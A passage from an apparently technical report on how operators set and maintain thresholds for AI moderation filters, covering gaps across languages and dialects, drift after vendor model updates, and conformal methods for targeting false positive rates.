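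Outside English, the models' accuracy fell more than their confidence did. Accuracy dropped by an average of 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. On the safety tasks, accuracy dropped by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. The largest losses were in judging toxicity, where accuracy on human-translated text fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. A confident score in Swahili was therefore a worse guide to toxicity than the same score in English.

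Yao and colleagues found that the answers their models acted on were rarely wrong in any language. Speakers of other languages got fewer automatic answers in that study, while in the other study the answers they got were also less accurate.

### Evidence that the gap can be small

Some developers report much more even results. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on English and ten languages spoken in India. Its F1 for prompts was 0.891 in English and between 0.872 and 0.887 in the others. For responses, F1 ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across all eleven. On six related languages that weren't in the training data, its F1 for prompts was lower, from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali.

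Training on a language evidently helps, but similar F1 scores don't mean similar error rates. Bramhecha and colleagues use weighted F1, which combines the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. On a test with equal numbers of each, swapping the false positive rate and the miss rate doesn't change the score.

| Hypothetical language | False positive rate | Miss rate | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
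| A | 5% | 19% | 0.879 |
| B | 19% | 5% | 0.879 |

With 99,000 harmless messages a day, speakers of language A would face 4,950 wrongful blocks and speakers of language B would face 18,810. The average score for IndicGuard's ten Indian languages is also 0.879. *IndicGuard* doesn't give separate error rates by language, so readers can't tell whether any of the ten resemble A or B.

The paper reports that the model wrongly refused 0% of safe prompts on a separate test of sensitive but harmless requests. However, the percentages published with that result imply that only about one prompt in 450 counted as safe. If so, the 0% is probably based on a single prompt.

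Google Translate produced the training data and most of the test data, and machine translation can make a test too easy. Du and colleagues compared versions of the same items and found that models were more accurate on text translated by a language model than on text translated by a person in all 23 comparisons. In a Tamil reading test, replacing the human translation with the language model's cut the accuracy gap with English from 15.3 points to 6.2. Google Translate may not have the same effect, but text from either system will differ from what a user in Chennai writes.

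OpenAI's evidence covers more languages but has a similar gap. When it introduced its current line of moderation models in 2024, OpenAI tested the new model in 40 languages and reported an improvement in 98% of them. The area under the precision-recall curve rose 6.4-fold for Telugu, 5.6-fold for Bengali and 4.6-fold for Marathi. That area can't exceed 1, so the old model's area for Telugu was at most 0.16.

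OpenAI also said that the new model performed better in Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian than the old model did in English. It didn't say that the new model performed as well in these languages as in English, and it gave no error rates for any of them.

### What a list of languages tells an operator

OpenAI's announcement names 15 of the 40 languages it tested: English, the nine above, Telugu, Bengali, Marathi, Khmer and Swati. For Khmer and Swati, it gives only a combined improvement of 70% for "low-resource languages" like them, which have little text to train on.

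Developers of open guard models claim support for anywhere from a handful of languages to 119 for Qwen3Guard, with 17 for PolyGuard. An operator can't judge from these lists how well a model works in a particular language, as PolyGuard's results in Arabic and Hindi show. A model can also do reasonably well in a language that isn't on its list. The toxicity classifier's developers list no Dutch training data, but the classifier flagged harmless text less often in Dutch than in English and also missed hate less often.

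The script matters too. Many users write Hindi in Devanagari, in Latin letters and mixed with English, so an operator who sees "Hindi" on a vendor's list should ask which of these the vendor tested.

### Dialects and groups within one language

English speakers don't all get the same filter either. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 by sending them about five million queries, all in English. The services came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google sister company whose service is called Perspective.

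The same service could be lenient on one kind of text and strict on another. On a collection of mostly subtle, machine-written hate, Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless items and missed 75% of the hateful ones. On a collection of short, explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42% and missed 21%. On the subtle collection, its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, so it ranked those items fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate.

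Results also depended on whom the text was about. One set contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. In another experiment, the auditors replaced words for a majority group with words for a minority and changed nothing else in the sentence. Mentioning gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average. That increase would move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5.

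The audit provides less evidence about dialect. The researchers examined a sample of false positives by hand and attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's errors to dialect. These shares depend on how much dialect the test collections contained, and they are not error rates for people who speak a dialect.

Earlier research that Sabadin and colleagues review measured the effect more directly, finding that classifiers trained on common collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The labels were part of the problem, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. An operator who used such labels to set a threshold for each dialect could preserve the bias it was trying to remove.

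Hartmann and colleagues criticise most of the services for giving operators little help with thresholds. The exception, Perspective, gave some advice on how to interpret a score of 0.7 as opposed to 0.9. The services have probably changed since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but operators can repeat the word-swapping test on their own filters with little effort.

### How many labels a separate threshold needs

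An operator can set a threshold for each language by labelling a sample of messages in that language and choosing the cutoff that gives the error rates it wants. According to studies of general classification, this takes a few hundred labels.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested a system that labels news articles in 16 African languages by topic and passes some to a person instead. A single threshold, set using labels from all the languages, met the paper's 90% reliability target on average, but only 79.5% of the labels the system gave Somali articles were correct. A threshold set using Somali labels raised this to 94.4%, but the system then passed 43% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%. The share of Nigerian Pidgin articles passed on stayed under 8%.

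The recommended number is 100 to 200 labels per language. Even 20 labels gave the right reliability on average, but an individual threshold could easily be 6 points off. With 200, the typical error was about 2 points.

Du and colleagues reached a similar figure. Thresholds set for each language using 50, 200 and 500 labels gave average accuracies of 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9% on new items, against a target of 95%. Using more than 200 labels therefore improved accuracy little. But meeting the target in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of the model's answers, compared with 85% in English.

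Too few labels can be worse than none. Yao and colleagues set thresholds on 83 labels per language, aiming for an error rate of no more than 5%. On new items, these thresholds broke the limit in 17 of 51 languages, while simply borrowing the English threshold broke it in 12. (Thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee need more labels still, often 300 to 500.)

A safety filter would probably need more than any of these figures, because its errors are rarer. If an operator checks 200 harmless messages in Tamil and the filter wrongly flags two, the best estimate of the false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 3.6%. The miss rate is harder to measure. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 200 random messages contain about two harmful ones, so the operator has to search for more examples or write them.

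The labels also have to come from traffic like what the filter will handle. In a second task, judging the sentiment of tweets, Vangala and Vangala set a threshold for Moroccan Arabic on one official set of tweets and tested it on another. Reliability fell from 90% to 80%, though both sets shared a dialect and a benchmark.

### One threshold for everyone or one for each language

Using a single threshold for every language seems fair if the scores are calibrated in each one, because two messages with the same score are then equally likely to be harmful. A single threshold is also easier to explain. An operator with separate thresholds would have to tell a Portuguese speaker why the filter blocks a message at 0.6 but allows an English message with the same score.

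The case for separate thresholds is that the same threshold can produce more errors for speakers of one language than another. The toxicity classifier scored harmless Portuguese sentences far higher than harmless French ones, for reasons unrelated to how Portuguese speakers behave. A higher threshold for Portuguese would keep the filter from wrongly flagging Portuguese sentences more often than French ones.

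An operator who sets a separate threshold for each language must still decide which error rate to make equal. When a classifier separates harmful from harmless messages better in one language than in another, matching the false positive rates usually leaves the miss rates unequal, and vice versa. Qwen3Guard 8B already flags harmless sentences at similar rates in English and Arabic, but misses seven times as much implicit hate in Arabic. Lowering the Arabic threshold until the miss rates matched would probably flag most of the harmless Arabic sentences. No threshold can make the model better at telling hateful Arabic sentences from harmless ones, so an operator with many Arabic-speaking users would do better to look for another model or hire reviewers who read Arabic.

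Separate thresholds also require the filter to identify the language of each message. Vangala and Vangala point out that language-identification software is itself weaker in languages with little training data, so it is likely to pick the wrong threshold for the speakers who most need a separate one. Short messages and names contain few clues to their language, and the software could easily mistake Hindi written in Latin letters for another language.

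Many people also mix languages within a sentence. An operator could apply the stricter of the two languages' thresholds to mixed text, which would stop a user from getting a threat past the filter by adding a few words in the language with the more lenient threshold. But this would also block more harmless messages from people who mix languages every day. Dialects are harder still, because choosing a threshold by dialect would in effect mean guessing a user's race or class.

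Translating every message into English first would avoid some of these problems, since the filter could then use its English threshold. In tests by Yao and colleagues, translation cut English's advantage at the 0.9 threshold from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. But a request to set an alarm is easy to translate. A translator that softened an insult, or turned a reclaimed slur into an ordinary one, would change what the filter was supposed to judge.

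## Does a setting keep its meaning when the model is updated?

A filter set to "medium" can start blocking a different share of harmless messages without any change to the setting, either because the vendor replaces the classifier or because users start writing about other things. An operator that never chose a setting also depends on the vendor's default, which the vendor can change.

### When a new model brings a new filter

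Google doesn't update the adjustable Gemini filters on its cloud platform for models it has already released, but it may change them for future models. An operator that moves to a newer Gemini model may therefore get a different filter too, and the filters have no version numbers of their own to show the change.

The definitions of harm can also change. In July 2024, Google defined hate speech in the Gemini API as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". By October 2026, Google defined it as content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people based on certain attributes. The old definition covers swearing, but the new one doesn't cover swearing alone. Google may have just described the same classifier more accurately, so a games studio that used this filter to keep swearing out of its dialogue would have to test whether the filter still blocks it.

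When OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in 2024, it promised scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". OpenAI's current guide warns that policies built on those scores may need recalibration. These statements are compatible, since scores can be more consistent without being identical, but operators should plan for recalibration.

Operators would need to recheck a threshold after a model update even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, because the same threshold can produce different numbers of wrongful blocks and misses. Suppose an old model gives 100 borderline messages a score of 0.75, and 75 of them are harmful. A threshold of 0.7 blocks all 100. A better model scores 50 of them at 0.9, of which 45 are harmful, and the other 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are harmful. Both models are calibrated, so a score of 0.7 means the same probability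 of harm in each, but the threshold now blocks only 50 messages. Wrongful blocks fall from 25 to 5, and misses rise from 0 to 30.

### What a dated name protects

An operator can request OpenAI's moderation model by a dated name, such as "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", or as "omni-moderation-latest". According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, a dated version, or snapshot, keeps performance and behaviour consistent. In May 2026, both names gave the same model because "latest" pointed to the September 2024 version, the only one listed.

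They will differ once OpenAI releases a successor and points "latest" to it. The operator's code will keep running, but its threshold will apply to a different model's scores. All the code examples in OpenAI's guide use "latest", and the sample result also gives it as the model's name, so an operator's logs might not show when the model changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls a replacement behind an unchanged name "product drift" and notes that an earlier test result doesn't show that it has expired.

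OpenAI has made such a change before. In *Moderation Model Changed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes a message saying that "text-moderation-latest" would change automatically the next day, while "text-moderation-stable" would stay the same. The user had never specified a model and didn't know whether the change applied to them. One day is also too short for most operators to test a new model and reset their thresholds.

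A dated name protects an operator only while the vendor keeps that model running. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2025 that it would shut down "text-moderation-007", along with the "stable" and "latest" versions, that October, giving operators six months to move to the newer model. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement.

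Amazon lets operators choose when to move to a newer filter. In June 2025, it introduced a Standard tier for Bedrock Guardrails and kept the existing filter as the Classic tier (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, operators who have not tested their thresholds have a reason to stay on Classic. This advice is for a different check, which tests whether a response matches its source material, but the same reasoning applies to harm filters.

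Bedrock also lets operators save versions of a guardrail, which AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes as snapshots of the guardrail the operator has been editing. A saved version preserves the operator's settings, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier behind them will stay the same.

### Google's default went from "block some" to "off"

Between 2024 and 2026, Google changed what the Gemini API does for an operator that sets nothing.

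| Date of documentation | Default | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Block some | All, with Gemini 1.5 in the examples |
| November 2025 | Block none | Newer stable models |
| November 2025 | Block some | All other models |
| October 2026 | Off | Gemini 2.5 and later |

(The 2025 rows leave out a category for election-related queries, which had its own defaults.)

An operator that never chose a filter setting and kept moving to Google's newest models therefore started with a filter that blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm and ended up with no adjustable filter. The only change it had to make in its code was the model's name. An operator that stayed on an older model may have kept the older default.

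Users saw no difference when the default changed from "block none" to "off", since neither setting blocks anything. But Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains that "block none" still returns safety ratings and "off" does not. An operator on the newest default therefore has no record of what a stricter setting would have blocked.

Google cites the "inherent safety" of its models as the reason for turning the filters off by default. Gemini may now refuse enough harmful requests by itself that most products don't need a second check, and Google still blocks some content, such as material that endangers children, at every setting, so the newer default may be no less safe overall. But the strength setting doesn't control when the model refuses, so an operator that believes it has a medium filter is mistaken about how its product works.

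An operator reading Google's documentation could easily have mistaken the default setting. In November 2025, one paragraph gave "block none" as the default for newer stable models, while another still described the default as blocking at medium probability and above. Google's cloud documentation gives "off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, but the instructions for one of its code samples still label medium as the default. An operator can avoid the problem by setting every category explicitly, even where the setting matches the current default.

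### How far scores have moved

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurement of drift in a moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective, which scores text for toxicity. The researchers took a public collection of about 100,000 sentences that Perspective had scored by September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. Among the prompts, which are the opening parts of the sentences, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%.

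The collection originally had 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of the score range, so the new scores show how the drift would have affected different thresholds.

| Threshold | Sentences flagged with old scores | Sentences flagged with new scores | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75,000 | 50,743 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 24,947 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25,000 | 5,228 | 79% |

A lenient operator with a threshold of 0.75 would have lost a much larger share of its blocks than a strict one with a threshold of 0.25, so no single percentage correction could have worked for both.

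These drops probably overstate the change on ordinary traffic, because the collection's creators chose sentences by their old scores. High scores are rare in ordinary text, so the 25,000 sentences taken from the top quarter of the score range included many that the old model had overrated. Almost any retraining would have lowered their scores.

Some of the changes clearly fixed mistakes. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a sentence with a misspelled swear word rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But Pozzobon and colleagues didn't have people relabel the collection, so they can't show how many of the roughly 10,000 prompts that dropped below 0.5 were harmless.

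Scores also changed within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the toxicity results of HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, when it had been running for less than six months. The share of output that counted as toxic changed for 13 of 37 models, and one model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw had told users that it couldn't announce every update.

Newer measurements of drift in commercial filters are hard to find. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, but it relies on the 2023 figures for drift and leaves further measurement to future work. Another review, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), cites the same 2023 study.

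*The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive releases from four families of open chat models on 200 trustworthiness items. Scores changed by an average of about 6 to 9 percentage points between neighbouring releases. Because these are chat models rather than filters, the results show only that a new release under a familiar name can behave quite differently.

Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which also rules out direct help with migration. Operators still using it will need a new filter, and their old thresholds will be meaningless there. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. An operator could run a replacement on the same texts and look for a threshold that flags the same share, but would have to get the texts from the original datasets, because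 the archive contains only scores and identifiers.

### Matching the threshold after an update

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. An operator can use the same idea to adjust its threshold. For example, its current threshold might be 0.80.

1. The operator collects 10,000 messages from its own traffic and has people confirm that they are harmless. This is its reference set. The old model flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 1%.
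2. Before switching, it scores the same messages with the new model. At 0.80, the new model flags 240 of them, or 2.4%.
3. It sorts the new scores from highest to lowest and finds that the 100th is 0.88. A threshold of 0.88 flags 100 messages again, assuming no ties.
4. It switches to the new model and the new threshold at the same time.

If the operator had kept the threshold at 0.80, the filter would have wrongly blocked 2,376 of the operator's 99,000 harmless messages a day instead of 990.

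Step 3 requires numerical scores and a threshold that the operator can move. If a filter offers only levels, the operator may find that "medium" now flags 2.4% of the reference set and the next most lenient level flags 0.4%, with no setting in between. Step 2 can also be difficult. Google's cloud filters rate the responses that Gemini writes, so an operator has no obvious way to submit stored responses. If the operator sends stored prompts to a new Gemini model instead, both the responses and the filter may have changed.

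The 100 messages the new model flags won't all be the same ones as before. Researchers call it a "negative flip" when a new version gets something wrong that the old one got right, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the new version is clearly better on average. A crisis line could keep its false positive rate at 1% while its filter stops blocking song lyrics and starts blocking pleas for help. The crisis line should therefore read the newly flagged messages as well as count them.

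### What happens to the misses

Resetting the threshold after an update so that the filter flags the same share of harmless messages keeps the false positive rate the same, but the miss rate can still change. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, which sets a threshold from safe examples in a similar way. To check the miss rate, the operator needs a second reference set of, say, 500 harmful messages.

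| Model and threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model at 0.80 | 100 (1%) | 100 (20%) |
| New model at 0.80 | 240 (2.4%) | 60 (12%) |
| New model at 0.88 | 100 (1%) | 130 (26%) |

At a setting of 0.80, the new model looks better at catching harm, but much of that comes from flagging more messages of every kind. When both models wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, the new one misses more harmful messages than the old one. A different new model could have missed only 70 harmful messages at the same false positive rate, and the results on the 10,000 harmless messages would have been the same.

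The operator in the table has to decide which error rate matters more. It could accept more misses, accept more wrongful blocks, or stay on the old model for as long as the vendor allows.

### When the traffic changes

Error rates depend on the traffic, so they can change even if the vendor changes nothing. Suppose a new scam spreads and a bank's customers start pasting suspicious messages into its help chat to ask whether they are real. Those questions are harmless, but they contain the scammers' threats and demands for money, so they may score much higher than the questions in the bank's reference set. A threshold matched on last year's questions would then block far more than 1% of this year's.

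*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) measured how badly a threshold can transfer, using a filter that checks AI agents' replies by comparing text. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. After they changed the wording of the tasks and the format of the source material, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate replies (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from the other.

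A true rate of 1% could easily produce a result of 0 out of 192, but a rate of 7.8% or 35.9% could not. The researchers changed the wording and the format together, so they can't tell which change did more damage. The higher threshold also cut the number of real problems the filter caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1. An operator using it would have lost most of the filter's protection without getting the low false positive rate they wanted.

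The fixed reference set can help an operator work out what has changed. If the filter gives the messages in that set new scores, the vendor has probably changed the classifier. If their scores stay the same but the filter flags a larger share of live traffic, the traffic has changed. People then need to label a sample of the newly flagged messages to find out whether the increase comes from more harmful messages or more false alarms.

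An operator therefore needs to keep the old reference set to detect changes to the classifier and regularly collect a new one to set the threshold. If it used only the old set, it would miss changes in what users write. If it replaced the old set every month, it couldn't tell whether a change came from its users or its vendor.

Moving the threshold won't always be enough. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested ways to repair a safety classifier in 100 episodes of drift. At the start, the classifier caught 81% of the harm and wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless items, and a repaired system had to come within 5 percentage points of both figures. In 13 episodes, the repair failed however many labelled items the researchers used. The standard was also loose for wrongful blocks, since the rate could rise from 1.9% to 6.9%. For an operator with 99,000 harmless messages a day, that would mean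 about 6,850 wrongful blocks instead of 1,900.

### The case for updating without asking

An operator that keeps a filter fixed also keeps its known mistakes. An operator that could have stayed on Perspective's 2020 model would still have been blocking the football club in 2023. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded terms justified retraining Perspective, but they object that Jigsaw did not label the versions. An operator that stays on Amazon's Classic tier to preserve its thresholds has support for only English, French and Spanish.

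Many operators will never build a reference set. A developer who put a filter on a recipe app two years ago and hasn't looked at it since is probably better off with automatic updates than with an old model, even if some updates make the filter worse for that app. Automatic updates also let a vendor block a newly discovered way around its filter for every customer at once. If operators had to approve each change, many would leave it open for months.

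This is a good argument for updating promptly, but it does little to justify updating silently. A vendor might have to keep an urgent fix quiet for a few days to avoid revealing the weakness, but it could still give the new model a dated name, return that name with every score and announce the change afterwards. *Silent Updates* (2026) also points out that after a silent update, the model in a company's compliance documents may no longer be the one its customers are using.

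An automatic update is riskier for an operator that has set its own threshold than for one that uses the vendor's flags, because the vendor can't adjust a threshold it doesn't know. The operator should use a dated version of the model where the vendor offers one, and test the successor while both are still available.

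## Could an operator state a target error rate instead?

Instead of choosing a word such as "medium" from a menu, an operator could make a request such as "block no more than 1% of harmless messages, and catch as much harm as that allows". A tester can check whether a filter meets this limit, which isn't possible with "medium". The request would also mean the same thing after a change of vendor, as long as the two vendors agree on which messages are harmless.

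Statisticians call this problem Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved a similar problem for statistical tests in the 1930s. Write *f*(*t*) for the false positive rate at threshold *t*, *m*(*t*) for the miss rate and α for the operator's limit. The system must then

choose *t* to minimise *m*(*t*), subject to *f*(*t*) ≤ α.

Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. With a limit of 1%, that is the middle setting in the 100,000-message example.

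The formula for the false positive rate doesn't include prevalence, so a vendor could promise a rate without knowing what share of the operator's users are malicious, which it couldn't do for precision.

### Why measuring 1% isn't enough

If the threshold is the lowest one that flags no more than 1% of a sample of harmless messages, the true rate is as likely to be above the limit as below it, because another sample would have given a slightly different threshold.

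In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this 1,000 times with a limit of 5%. Each time, they drew 1,000 items, about half of them harmless in this report's terms, and picked the lowest threshold that kept the sample's error rate within the limit. The true error rate was below 5% in only about half of the simulations.

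An operator takes the same risk if it resets its threshold after an update so that the filter again flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages. With that many messages, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, which most operators could accept. With a few hundred messages, it could easily be double the limit.

### Ranking a message against harmless ones

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turns scores into guarantees by ranking. The operator needs a reference set of *n* harmless messages, which the classifier has scored but not trained on. The conformal p-value of a new message *x* is

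*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of reference messages that score at least as high as *x*) / (*n* + 1).

The filter blocks the message if *p*(*x*) is no greater than the target.

Suppose an operator has 19 harmless messages, the highest of which score 0.92, 0.71 and 0.55, and its target is 10%.

| Score of new message | Reference messages at least as high | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Block |
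| 0.80 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Block |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | Allow |

If a new message is harmless and resembles the 19 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The filter blocks it only if it ranks in the top two, which happens 10% of the time. For a target of 1%, the operator needs at least 99 reference messages, because with fewer the p-value can't be as low as 0.01.

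If a message has a p-value of 0.05, about 5% of harmless messages would look at least as suspicious. That doesn't mean the message has a 5% chance of being harmless. On a site with almost no harmful traffic, most messages with that p-value would be harmless.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled a new harmless message into the reference set, no one could do better than chance at picking it out. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the classifier is. Even if the classifier assigned scores at random, the filter would block 1% of harmless messages, as promised, but it would catch only 1% of harmful ones.

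The promise also holds only on average over all the reference sets an operator might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. An operator has only one set, which may give a higher false positive rate than the target. With a 1% target, 1,000 reference messages and no tied scores, there is about a 46% chance that the actual false positive rate is above 1%, and a 5% chance that it is above roughly 1.6%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a particular reference set, at a confidence level the user chooses.

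### Testing one threshold at a time

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to get that confidence. The user chooses a limit α on the error rate and an acceptable chance δ that the method will accept a threshold that exceeds it. For each threshold, the method starts by assuming that the error rate is above the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the results would be very unlikely in that case.

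To limit the false positive rate, the operator can start with a high threshold that flags almost nothing and lower it step by step, stopping at the first threshold that fails. The hypothetical run below uses 1,000 harmless messages, a limit of 1% and a δ of 5%.

| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Chance of so few if the true rate were 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05% | Pass |
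| 0.90 | 3 | 1.0% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 4 | 2.9% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 6 | 12.9% | Fail |

The operator sets the threshold at 0.85. At 0.80, the filter flagged only 0.6% of the sample, but a filter with a true flag rate of 1% would flag that few by chance about one time in eight.

Testing many thresholds usually raises the chance of accepting a bad one. The fixed order avoids this, because the method can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

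*Learn then Test* assumes that the labelled messages are independent draws from the same traffic the filter will handle. This assumption is a little stricter than exchangeability, and operators can violate it without noticing. For example, fifty near-identical messages from one customer count as fifty labels but provide about as much information as one.

The method also handles error rates that don't move steadily with the threshold, such as precision. An operator could ask that at least 80% of blocks be correct, but would have to test again whenever prevalence changed.

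### How many labels it takes

The smallest useful reference set is one in which the filter flags nothing. If the true rate were α, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* harmless messages would be (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula that Tong and colleagues use for their minimum sample:

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, an operator needs 299 harmless messages to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

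With only 299 labeled reference messages, the threshold has to be at least as high as their highest score, and the filter would block about 0.3% of harmless messages on average. Since the operator would accept 1%, the filter would miss harm that it could have caught with a lower threshold. More labels allow the threshold to come down. The table shows how many reference messages the filter may flag for a limit of 1%.

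| Harmless messages labelled | Conformal p-values (average guarantee) | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | Impossible |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 |

With 10,000 labels, an operator gives up little to get 95% confidence. People don't have to read all 10,000 messages, because only the high-scoring ones affect the threshold. An operator could take a random sample of the example traffic and read down from the highest score until it had found 83 harmless messages. It would read about 160 messages in all, and it would need only a rough estimate of how many of the rest are harmless.

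The confidence applies to the whole procedure. If 1,000 operators each set a threshold this way, up to about 50 would have a filter that exceeds the limit, and no operator would know whether its own filter was one of them.

### What happened with emails

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal p-values on 39,935 public emails. The harmful ones were a mix of phishing and ordinary spam. The test used three classifiers. The researchers trained one of them, a small language model called BERT, on some of the emails. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, older general-purpose models that they simply asked for the probability that each email was phishing.

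With a target of 1%, they compared an ordinary threshold, chosen on a separate validation set, with a conformal threshold based on 2,000 legitimate emails. They tested both on 7,991 other emails, about half of them harmful.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary: false positives | Ordinary: harm caught | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
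| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds kept all three classifiers within the target. Claude's miss rate on harmful emails doubled from 6.2% to 12.5%, and GPT-4o's rose from about a ninth to nearly half.

GPT-4o did so badly because it used only ten different scores. A threshold can't separate two emails with the same score, so there were only a few places to put it. One allowed 1.5% false positives, which was too many. The next one up allowed 0.1%, and the operator had no better option. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, both standard corrections, couldn't help because they leave tied emails tied.

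The ordinary threshold may have been a weak baseline. If its true false positive rate was 4%, it should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, while the 1% target allowed 17, which is too large a gap to be chance. Perhaps the 1% mark fell within a large group of emails with the same score, and the filter flagged the whole group. An operator who counted the flagged validation emails would have noticed and raised the threshold a step, without needing p-values. Bista and colleagues say that conformal calibration only chooses among existing thresholds and doesn't make the classifier any better at telling emails apart.

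They also varied the target. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the share of harm caught.

| Target | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1%, 96.8% | 0.0%, 4.0% | 0.1%, 56.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.3%, 99.2% | 0.2%, 72.9% | 0.1%, 56.4% |
| 1% | 0.6%, 99.5% | 0.8%, 87.5% | 0.1%, 56.4% |
| 5% | 5.2%, 99.9% | 0.8%, 87.5% | 1.5%, 88.7% |
| 10% | 9.7%, 100% | 6.0%, 97.0% | 6.7%, 95.3% |

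An operator that relaxed its target from 1% to 5% with Claude would have got the same filter. So an operator that states a target error rate still has only a few distinct settings if the classifier's scores are coarse. The problem would be worse with a filter that returns only four levels.

Finer scores helped. The researchers let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three of them, which produced 105 different scores and caught 73.2% of the harm with 0.5% false positives. Averaging three answers triples the cost of every check. Breaking ties at random caught 80.0% with 1.1% false positives, but about one decision in six then depended on a random number, so the filter could block an email and later allow an identical one.

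### Settings with error rates attached

Bista and colleagues turn the p-values into four tiers of action.

| p-value | Action | Most legitimate emails that can get this action or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Let through | 100% |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Review by an analyst | 10% |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Review by a specialist | 1% |
| 0.005 or below | Block, reversibly | 0.5% |

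These are effectively strength settings, and an operator can see how each one affects harmless users. Out of 99,000 harmless messages a day, the filter would on average block at most 495, and would block or send to human reviewers a total of at most 9,900. A small company would see that it can't staff the first tier of review, and could lower 0.10 to a rate its reviewers can handle.

An operator can't tell from the tiers how much harm each one stops. Blocking at 0.5% stopped 99.2% of harmful emails with BERT and 56.4% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results were identical at 0.5% and 1%, with no email falling between the two, so its specialists would have had nothing to do. Any vendor that offered such settings would have to report the miss rate for each, or an operator could choose 0.5% because it sounds very safe and get a filter that misses over 40% of harmful emails.

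### When the emails come from somewhere else

All of this assumes that future harmless messages will resemble the reference set. To test what happens when they don't, Bista and colleagues took the reference emails from one source and the test emails from another. The sources were staff email from Enron, a collapsed energy company, and a public collection made for testing the SpamAssassin spam filter.

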